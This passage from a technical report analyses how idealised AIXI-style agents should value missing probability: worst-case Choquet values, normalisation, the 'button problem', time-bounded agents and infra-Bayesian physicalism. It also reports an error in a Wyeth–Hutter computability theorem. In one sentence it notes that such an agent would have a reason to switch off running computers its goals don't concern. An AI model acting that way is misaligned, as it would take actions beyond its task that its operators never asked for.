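| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

The recursive agent plays safe in the first row and takes the risk in the other two. The Choquet agent takes the risk in all three rows, and its two values always differ by 1/3.

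This follows from a more general property of the integral. Schmeidler (1986) showed in *Integral representation without additivity* that Choquet integrals are the continuous ways of valuing bounded functions for which the value of f + g is the value of f plus the value of g whenever f and g never move in opposite directions. A constant never moves, so it meets this condition with any function, but two bets on opposite outcomes don't meet it. In the two-branch example, a prize of 1 for the left branch is worth 0.5 and a prize of 1 for the right branch is worth 0.3, but holding both guarantees a prize and is worth 1.

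### Is the missing probability a chance of death?

Martin and colleagues read the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this reading is coherent if one takes each program literally, as a hypothesis about a world that might end. But one can also use the mixture because it predicts well, without believing that any of its programs is the true world. On that view, a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions.

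Wyeth, who published an informal account of these ideas in April 2025, gave two further reasons against the death reading. One is that programs tend to stop after histories that are easy to describe, many of which have nothing to do with danger. Suppose the agent has received the same percept in every cycle, and some 100-bit program returns this percept 10^99 times and then stops. That program alone adds about 10^-30 to the missing probability at cycle 10^99. But the missing probabilities along the whole history add up to at most 1, so at about 99% of the cycles whose numbers have 100 digits, the missing probability is below 10^-98. There is no reason to think the agent is in so much more danger at cycle 10^99 than at those cycles.

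The other reason is that AIXI can foresee its destruction without expecting its history to end. AIXI's model places the agent outside the environment, so AIXI cannot directly represent the machine it runs on. If it had learned how its sensors and motors work, it would presumably predict that smashing the machine would lead to blank percepts and actions that have no effect. That history of blanks would never end, so it would add nothing to the missing probability.

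Missing probability and danger can therefore each occur without the other. They may still overlap somewhat, since an event that destroys the agent may also be a natural place for a program to stop. But using missing probability to measure danger would require evidence that the overlap is large, and neither side has provided any.

### Reasons for and against pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Someone who knows nothing about how a history continues could just as well assume the best, or something in between. Wyeth saw no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism, even without probabilities.

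But Wyeth also described a possible technical reason. Suppose an algorithm can compute the worst-case value of every finite history, and these values don't depend on the agent's actions. For any history x, we can then write a program that behaves normally until x has occurred and afterwards always returns the percept with the lowest worst-case value. The extra instructions have the same length for every x. If x has a short description, the whole program is short too, so the universal prior already gives substantial weight to a very bad continuation.

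The same construction works for the best continuation if an algorithm can compute best-case values. The universal prior then gives substantial weight to both extremes, which is closer to the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule of taking a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes. The argument also concerns programs that keep printing, whose predictions the agent already includes in its average, so it doesn't show what to do with the probability of programs that stop.

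A related result is that an algorithm's average running time under the universal prior grows as fast as its worst-case running time. Suppose a sorting algorithm needs about n log n steps on most lists of length n but n² steps on the worst one. A short program can test every list of length n and print the slowest, so the universal prior gives that list at least a fixed share of the weight. If this share is 2^-50, the average running time is at least 2^-50 × n², which is of the same order as the worst case. At that share, however, the slow list starts to dominate the average only when n exceeds about 6 × 10^16.

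In February 2025, Wyeth asked whether a computable agent that plans against the universal prior should be pessimistic for the same reason. Wyeth's notes mostly proved a version of this claim, but Wyeth had put the project aside and was looking for someone to finish it.

One reader of Wyeth's informal account offered a different defence. An agent can steer events it understands, but not those it knows nothing about. Those events will probably turn out about average, which is much worse than what the agent could have arranged. This is a reason to expect less from the unknown than from a well-understood plan. But it supports giving unfinished histories an average value, and the worst case may be far below that.

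### Normalisation

The main rival treatment is normalisation, the rescaling of the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, which goes back to Solomonoff. In the two-branch example, the left branch rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and the right branch from 0.3 to 0.375, which gives an expected utility of 0.5:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| An ending worth 0 | 0.40 |
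| Worst-case value (Choquet integral) | 0.44 |
| Normalisation | 0.50 |
| Best-case value | 0.60 |

Normalisation fits the view that the missing probability is ignorance, and Wyeth cites a prediction result in its favour. In this result, an adversary freely chooses every odd-numbered symbol of a sequence, and each even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it. A program that prints the whole sequence may not exist, so the usual guarantees don't apply. The normalised prior still learns to predict the even-numbered symbols, but the original prior can fail because it may keep leaving a substantial share of its probability unassigned to any symbol.

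There is more than one way to normalise, however. Suppose two programs have equal weight. One prints 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise prints nothing, and the other always prints 0. If we rescale the mixture, 1 gets a probability of 1/3. If we instead rescale each program's predictions before mixing them with equal weights, 1 gets 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical method for redistributing the missing probability.

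The normalised prior is no longer lower semicomputable, and Leike and Hutter (2017) prove that for some universal machines, no algorithm can approximate it from above either. This matters more for finding a lower bound on an expected utility than for predicting the next symbol.

Normalisation can make an agent reckless when the danger is real. In the perilous environment, it removes every possibility that the environment ends, so the agent values the risky policy at 2, double the value of the safe one. The Choquet agent also takes the risk, but it accounts for a possible ending and values the risky policy at 4/3 instead of 2.

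### Why worst-case values can be approximated from below

Wyeth and Hutter found that worst-case values have an advantage in computability. As an algorithm runs the environment programs, its estimate of the Choquet value can only rise, so each estimate is a lower bound. The estimate of the recursive value may also fall if some rewards are negative, so it gives no such bound.

Consider an environment that first runs a program q without returning any percept. If q halts, the environment returns the same reward in every cycle from then on. Let the possible rewards be −1 and 0, with weights that add up to 1:

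| Reward if q halts | Value | While q is running | If q halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Recursive | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | Choquet | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | Recursive | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Choquet | −1 | 0 |

An algorithm that estimates the recursive value starts at 0 and may later have to lower its estimate to −1, whereas one that estimates the Choquet value starts at −1 and never has to lower its estimate.

Their theorem on computability covers any utility of infinite histories that is lower semicomputable and never negative. A bounded utility with negative values qualifies after we add a large enough constant, which doesn't change the agent's choices. The theorem makes these claims:

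1. The worst-case extension of the utility to finite histories is lower semicomputable, "hence continuous".
2. If the probabilities of histories under a policy are lower semicomputable, so is the policy's Choquet value.
3. If the environment is lower semicomputable, so is the maximum of the Choquet value over all policies.

The proof requires lower bounds on infima over infinitely many continuations. To confirm that every continuation of x is worth more than b, an algorithm reads further and further along all of them at once. Each cycle has finitely many possible actions and percepts, so by Kőnig's lemma, if the estimates for every continuation eventually exceed b, they all do so by some common cycle, and the algorithm can stop there. The same lemma guarantees an endless path of promising plans.

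### The button problem as a counterexample

The theorem is too strong as stated. A counterexample is the button problem, which the paper uses on the same page to show that a utility can have no best policy. This observation is original to this report.

The button's utility is lower semicomputable. An algorithm can read the history cycle by cycle, estimating 0 until it finds the first press, at cycle t, and 1 − 1/t from then on. The estimates never decrease and converge to the correct utility for every history, including the one in which the agent never presses. The utility is never negative, and the environment is simple and computable and never ends. The button problem therefore satisfies every assumption of the theorem.

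But the utility isn't continuous, as Wyeth and Hutter point out when they introduce the example. The maximum over policies doesn't exist either, since no policy reaches the supremum of 1.

The mistake is inferring "continuous" from "lower semicomputable". If an estimate exceeds b after the algorithm has read n cycles, every history that begins with those n cycles is worth more than b. So the worst-case values rise to the true utility along every history, which makes the utility lower semicontinuous. The argument doesn't bound the best-case values. A lower semicontinuous function on a compact space always has a minimum but may not have a maximum, and an agent that maximises utility needs the maximum.

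Valuing unfinished histories differently wouldn't help, because the environment never ends. No probability is missing, so the Choquet integral equals the ordinary expected utility.

The error doesn't affect their definition of the generalised AIXI, which requires a continuous utility. Adding the same requirement to the theorem repairs it, because a best policy then exists. Requiring upper semicontinuity would be enough, since a lower semicomputable utility is already lower semicontinuous.

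There seems to be no corrected version. Wyeth and Hutter's December 2025 preprint has a single version, and dblp's publication list for Cole Wyeth, last updated in February 2026, contains only the preprint and the conference paper. Wyeth described the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and expected a fuller journal version to follow.

### What remains of the theorem

Without continuity, an algorithm can still approximate the supremum over all policies from below. There are uncountably many policies, so the algorithm searches finite plans instead of examining policies one at a time. At stage n, it considers each of the finitely many plans for the first n cycles and runs the environment programs for n steps. It gives each history the best lower bound found so far on that history's worst-case value, then records the highest expected value among the plans.

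The value recorded at each stage never exceeds the supremum, because any policy that begins with the chosen plan earns at least that value, whatever it does afterwards. The recorded values also approach the supremum, because each policy's value is the limit of the value guaranteed by its first n cycles. For any policy, the recorded values therefore eventually come arbitrarily close to its value or exceed it.

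In the button problem, the best plan at stage n is to press in cycle n, which guarantees a value of 1 − 1/n. This value is 0.5 at stage 2, 0.9 at stage 10 and 0.999 at stage 1,000, and it converges to the correct supremum of 1. But the plans converge to never pressing, which earns 0. An agent that calculates one stage further in every cycle and always follows the newest plan keeps postponing the press.

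Mennen's remedy of committing once to a nearly optimal policy works here because the agent knows that no history is worth more than 1 and can therefore tell how close a plan comes to the supremum. In general, the agent has only the lower bounds and no upper bound close to the supremum, so it can't tell when a plan is good enough to keep.

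## Running-time limits and worst-case values in one agent

The Choquet integral lets an agent value the probability that goes missing because some programs never print again. An agent with limited computing time loses more probability, because other programs need more steps than it can give them to print their next bit. In the essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (3 April 2025), Wyeth noted that every approximation of the universal prior has this "further gap" and suggested treating the slow programs like those that never print again, as making no prediction.

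On the toy machine, only programs B (weight 1/4) and C (weight 1/8) fit the data 010. If a program that has broken off could continue in any way, the agent can only give a range for the probability that a 1 comes next:

| Steps | B has printed | C has printed | Probability that 1 follows 010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 010 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 45 | 0101 | 01 | 2/3 to 1 |
| 65 | 010101 | 010 | 2/3 to 1 |
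| 1,000 | 010101… | 010 | 2/3 to 1 |

B's fourth symbol, at step 40, closes most of the gap, but C's share stays open forever.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Wyeth wrote that infra-Bayesian physicalism "apparently" formalizes this idea. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 essay *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives the agent joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of a finite set of programs. As elsewhere in infra-Bayesianism, these beliefs form a set of probability distributions, so the agent can be entirely ignorant of what a program will output.

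The theory also estimates which programs the universe runs. If the universe runs a program, the state of the world should depend on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the universe doesn't run the program is at most 0.4. That probability may even be zero, because a closer look at the world could reveal other traces of the program. For this reason, the theory can establish only that the universe runs a program, never that it doesn't.

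Kosoy and Appel use the worst-case rule again to define the loss of a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own history. If the universe stops running the agent's computations after some history, they give that history the loss of its worst continuation, so death is always the worst outcome.

Kosoy and Appel's theory requires that running more computations never makes things worse, a condition they call the monotonicity principle. They find this odd because people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. A year later, Kosoy still regarded the principle as the strongest objection to the theory, and has since proposed a version that doesn't require it.

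This part of the theory concerns programs that the universe doesn't run, so it doesn't quite address the gap that Wyeth described, which comes from programs that the agent hasn't had time to run. The relevant part for that gap is how the theory treats the agent's uncertainty about those programs' outputs. In the podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism handles such uncertainty to some extent, and handles it better if the agent also has a computer to experiment on, a set-up Kosoy calls Turing reinforcement learning. The agent can prepare for every possible output of a program until the computer returns the actual one.

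Kosoy also told Filan that the agent shouldn't just average over the possibilities, because an average gives reliable results only if the agent's prior contains something that matches the truth. For example, an agent might understand the even-numbered bits of a sequence and assume that the odd-numbered ones are fair coin flips. If the odd bits follow some other pattern, this mistake can also stop it from learning the even ones. If the agent instead uses the minimum over a set of environments, it is guaranteed at least the expected utility it calculated, as long as the true environment is in the set.

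Kosoy and Appel assume a fixed last cycle, so their agent can't delay endlessly. In the button problem, it would press the button by that cycle. They mention in a footnote that some programs never halt, which leaves the full list of outputs ill-defined, but say this doesn't matter much for their purposes.

### The combined agent

An agent that combines a running-time limit with worst-case values is simple to define. Neither Wyeth nor Kosoy and Appel study this agent, and the calculations about it below are original to this report. Let U be a utility that is never negative. With a limit of T steps, the agent works as follows:

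1. List all environment programs of up to T bits, and give a program of n bits the weight 2^-n.
2. For each policy π, run each program q for T steps and supply π's actions whenever q asks for one. This produces a finite history h.
3. Set the value of h to the infimum of U over all infinite continuations of h.
4. Multiply each value by the weight of its program and add up the results. The sum is the policy's score, V_T(π).
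5. Follow the policy with the highest score.

No program can complete more than T cycles in T steps, so only the first T cycles of a policy affect its score. That leaves finitely many plans to compare, so a highest-scoring plan always exists. The agent is computable if the worst-case values are computable. In later cycles, the agent drops every program that contradicts its history. A program that hasn't yet reached the current cycle adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the choice.

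A fixed policy's score never decreases as T increases. Running a program for longer either leaves its history unchanged or extends it, and extending a history never lowers its worst-case value. Programs included only at a higher limit contribute zero or more to the score.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the cycles have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Program q1 has weight 1/2 and returns a reward of 1 every 10 steps. Program q2 has weight 1/4. It returns a reward of 1 after 20 steps and then never produces another output.

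| Steps T | Value in q1 | Value in q2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.969 | 0.5 | 0.609 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The policy's scores converge to its Choquet value under the uncapped prior whenever U is lower semicontinuous, because the worst-case values then rise to the true utility along every infinite history. Wyeth and Hutter take a similar limit in their computability proof, but they cut histories off after a number of cycles, whereas the combined agent cuts them off after a number of steps. If U isn't lower semicontinuous, the scores still converge, but the limit may be too low. For example, with the bonus for living forever, the scores approach 1 for an endless life that is worth 2.

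Worst-case values also explain why the scores rise. The capped prior is a semimeasure, so each score is a Choquet integral and equals the lowest expected utility among the compatible probability measures. Raising T rules out some of those measures and adds none, so the minimum can't fall. Wyeth's suggestion needs no new mathematics because the same integral covers both programs that have stopped and programs that are slow.

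### Four time budgets for the button

An agent that acts on preliminary estimates, such as Leike and Hutter's limit-computable agent, needs a schedule for when to stop calculating and act. In the button problem, that schedule determines whether the agent ever presses the button.

Suppose the agent knows it faces the button, so only one program matters. If its simulation reaches cycle N, a policy that first presses at cycle t scores 1 − 1/t when t is at most N, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore always plans to press in the last cycle it can simulate.

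| Time budget | Plan in cycle k | First press | Utility | First press if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation always ends at cycle 10 | Press at 10 | Cycle 10 | 0.9 | Cycle 4 |
| Simulation reaches ten cycles ahead | Press at k + 10 | Never | 0 | Cycle 4 |
| Simulation reaches cycle 2k | Press at 2k | Never | 0 | Cycle 4 |
| One plan at the start, T to infinity | Press at N, which goes to infinity | Never, in the limit | 0 | Cycle 4 |

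With the first budget, the time limit acts as a fixed lifetime. But this agent is useless after cycle 10, because it can't simulate anything that happens later. If the button first appeared in cycle 11, pressing and not pressing would get the same score.

A budget that always reaches ten cycles ahead reproduces the moving horizon, so the agent postpones pressing the button in every cycle. A small implementation detail can determine whether a budget ends at a fixed cycle or moves ahead with the agent. Suppose the agent runs the button program for 100 steps before each decision, and each cycle takes 10 steps. If it restarts the program every time, the simulation always ends at cycle 10 and the agent earns 0.9. If it saves the program's state and continues from the present, which seems like an improvement, the simulation always reaches ten cycles ahead and the agent earns 0.

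An agent whose computing power grows with age does no better. If its simulation in cycle k reaches cycle 2k, it plans in cycle 10 to press at cycle 20, and in cycle 20 to press at cycle 40. From cycle 2 on, the agent presses in the first cycle in which its simulation ends at the current cycle. If it can always simulate at least one cycle ahead, it never presses, and faster growth only makes it plan to press even later.

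Under the last budget, the agent does not replan. It simulates N cycles, commits to pressing at cycle N and earns 1 − 1/N. As N grows, its plans converge to never pressing, as do plans whose values approach the supremum from below.

Every policy's score still converges to its true value, but the scores don't all converge at the same rate. For any N, some policy presses later than N, and its score of 0 is wrong by almost 1. With γ = 0.9, a press after cycle 44 is worth less than 0.01, so simulating 44 cycles gives every policy's value to within 0.01. That is why all four agents in the last column press in cycle 4.

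The less pessimistic version of the rule, which fixes the policy and assumes the worst only about the percepts, doesn't help here. Because the utility depends only on when the agent presses, this version would give every policy its exact value at any T, and no policy would have the highest score. Assuming the worst about its own future actions as well gives the agent a best plan in each cycle, although that plan keeps changing.

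### Doubts about whether the interaction will continue

An agent that is less sure of its environment may eventually press the button. Suppose 1% of the remaining weight belongs to programs that behave like the button until cycle 1,000 and then stop. If the agent hasn't pressed by then, these programs leave unfinished histories with a worst-case value of 0. In cycle 1,000, pressing scores 0.999 and waiting scores at most 0.99, so the agent presses.

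The universal prior always contains such programs, because every environment program has a copy that counts to m cycles and then stops, and the copy needs only enough extra bits to describe m. Suppose a copy that stops after 2^j cycles needs 20 extra bits for the instructions and about 2 log₂ j bits to state j. At j = 30, the copies have about 2^(−29.8) of the remaining weight, while waiting can gain at most 2^(−30). The agent therefore presses by cycle 2^30, or about one billion. The same comparison applies to the agents that simulate ten cycles ahead or up to cycle 2k, if their simulations include these copies.

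The missing probability thus acts like a discount, with weights similar to the 2^(−K(t)) that Hutter favoured. But this safeguard is weak, because it may take a billion cycles to take effect and disappears if the designer normalises the probabilities or assumes the worst only about percepts. It also depends on programs that stop, and Wyeth doubts that we can learn much about real danger from them.

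### Accepting a plan that is good enough

Mennen's remedy of accepting any policy within ε of the supremum works only if the agent commits to its choice, since an agent that keeps choosing again can postpone the press forever. If the agent may reconsider, the rule has to make it press as soon as pressing immediately is within ε of the supremum. For ε = 0.1, this means pressing in cycle 10 for a reward of 0.9.

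This assumes that the agent knows the supremum. The combined agent has only the score of the best plan it can simulate, so it presses earlier:

| Best value used for comparison | First press | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The true supremum, 1 | Cycle 10 | 0.9 |
| Best plan up to cycle 10 | Cycle 5 | 0.8 |
| Best plan up to ten cycles ahead | Cycle 7 | 0.857 |
| Best plan up to cycle 2k | Cycle 5 | 0.8 |

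Suppose, for example, that in cycle k the agent's simulation reaches cycle 2k. In cycle 5, the best plan the agent finds is to press at cycle 10 for 0.9. Pressing now earns 0.8, which is only 0.1 less and so within the designer's chosen tolerance, and the agent presses. Its reward is 0.2 below the supremum, twice the tolerance, and the agent cannot detect this from its lower bounds.

Most problems have no button, so a general version of the rule needs a definition of acting now. The agent could choose, from all plans within ε of the supremum, the one that secures its value in the fewest cycles. A plan secures a value once the worst continuation of its history is worth at least that much.

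In a known, deterministic environment, this rule prevents endless delay. Suppose the chosen plan secures its value by cycle 10. After the agent has followed it for one cycle, the plan still secures that value by cycle 10. The supremum can't have risen, because the agent's options have only narrowed, so the plan still qualifies. Any plan that replaces it must secure its value at least as early, so the deadline never moves later.

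The argument also needs a lower semicontinuous utility, since otherwise there may be no good plan that secures its value within a finite number of cycles. The argument doesn't cover an agent whose estimate of the supremum rises as it computes more. A plan that was good enough under an earlier estimate may fall short under a later one, and its replacement may take longer.

### Futures that take long to simulate

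Worst-case values have a side effect when some futures take more steps to simulate than others. Suppose two environment programs, q1 and q2, each have half of the remaining weight, and the agent chooses once between left and right. The table gives the utility of each future and the number of steps the program needs to establish it.

| | In q1 | In q2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 (100 steps) | 0.4 (100 steps) | 0.4 |
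| Right | 0.3 (100 steps) | 1 (1,000,000 steps) | 0.65 |

With a limit of 1,000 steps, q2 doesn't finish describing what happens after the agent goes right, so the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. If that continuation is worth 0, going right scores 0.15, and the agent goes left instead, losing more than a third of the available value. It goes right only once the limit reaches a million steps.

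The agent can severely underrate a policy this way, but it never overrates one. If the slow future had been worth 0, the score of 0.15 would have been correct. The bias appears only when running time depends on the agent's action. If q2 were equally slow after left and right, its unfinished histories would add the same amount to both scores.

The agent's actions often affect how many steps per cycle its environment takes to simulate. A room full of running computers presumably takes more steps than an empty one, so the combined agent would have a reason to switch the computers off, even if its utility function doesn't depend on them.

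Discounting doesn't remove the bias. With γ = 0.9, simulating the first 44 cycles, which matter most, takes 440 steps at 10 steps per cycle, but about 35 trillion if cycle n takes 2^n steps.

A speed prior has a similar bias if its missing probability also gets the worst-case value. In the variant by Filan, Hutter and Leike, a history that takes a million steps has 1/10,000 of the weight it would have if it took 100. The slow future in q2 adds only 0.00005 to the score of going right, relative to the weight of the fast histories. More computing time doesn't help, because the low weight is part of the prior. With a plain limit, the mistake in this example disappears once the limit reaches a million steps.

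The agent would never act if it tried to treat all futures equally by running each program for as long as it takes to describe, say, 44 cycles. Some programs never get that far, and the agent would wait for them forever.

Normalisation avoids the pessimism by ignoring unfinished programs, but the agent then overvalues actions whose bad outcomes are slow to simulate. Suppose going right is now worth 0.5 in q1 and 0 in q2, and q2 again needs a million steps to compute its value. After 1,000 steps, the normalised agent considers only q1, so it values going right at 0.5 and prefers it to going left, which is worth 0.4. The true value of going right is 0.25, which is also the worst-case score.

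### Predicting the output of unfinished programs

Wyeth suspected that treating unfinished programs as making no prediction was "only a poor man's logical induction". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that assigns probabilities to the outputs of long-running computations, among other things. Wyeth thought that using the internal structure of unfinished computations and the relations between them would be much more effective.

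For example, suppose two programs multiply the same two enormous numbers, one by a fast method and the other by repeated addition, and each returns a reward of 1 if the last digit of the product is 6. Once the fast program has returned its reward, anyone who understands both methods knows what the slow one will return. The combined agent still gives the slow program's future its worst-case value, because it uses only what each program has printed so far.

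AIXItl could use this relation if one of its candidate programs had a short enough proof of it. A logical inductor can assign the relation a high probability without a proof.

The agent needs only a rough estimate to choose between left and right. If it gives probability p to the slow future being worth 1, and otherwise expects 0, right is worth 0.15 + 0.5p, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 1/2. An agent that had often seen programs like q2 end well could go right after a thousand steps instead of a million.

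Using probabilities for unfinished computations gives up the guarantee that worst-case scores provide. A worst-case score is a lower bound at every T and never has to come down, whereas a probability may rise or fall as evidence arrives. At p = 0.8, the agent values going right at 0.55, but the true value is only 0.15 if the slow future turns out to be worthless. Which method is better depends on how well the agent can predict programs it hasn't finished running and how harmful a wrong prediction would be.

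Wyeth mentioned another possible advantage of logical induction, which is that a model could leave some things unpredicted and still predict later ones. A program in Solomonoff's mixture prints its symbols in order. If the percept in cycle 5 takes a million steps to compute, the program can't print the percept of cycle 6 until those steps are done, even if the cycle 6 percept is trivial to compute. The worst-case rule then treats every cycle from 5 onwards as the worst case. Kosoy's hypotheses can avoid this problem because a hypothesis can describe the even bits of a sequence and leave the odd ones open.

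But Wyeth also left open whether the simpler method might be enough if the agent had a scratchpad for mathematics, and noted a resemblance to one of Kosoy's designs. The agent could run small computations on the scratchpad and observe the results as part of its history. If two methods of multiplication always gave the same answer, it could learn this as it learns any other regularity.

Better predictions would correct the agent's choice between left and right, but they wouldn't give the original button problem a best press time. An agent that knows it faces the button already scores every press within reach exactly. Predicting further ahead without running the program would only move the planned press to a later cycle, as a larger time budget does.
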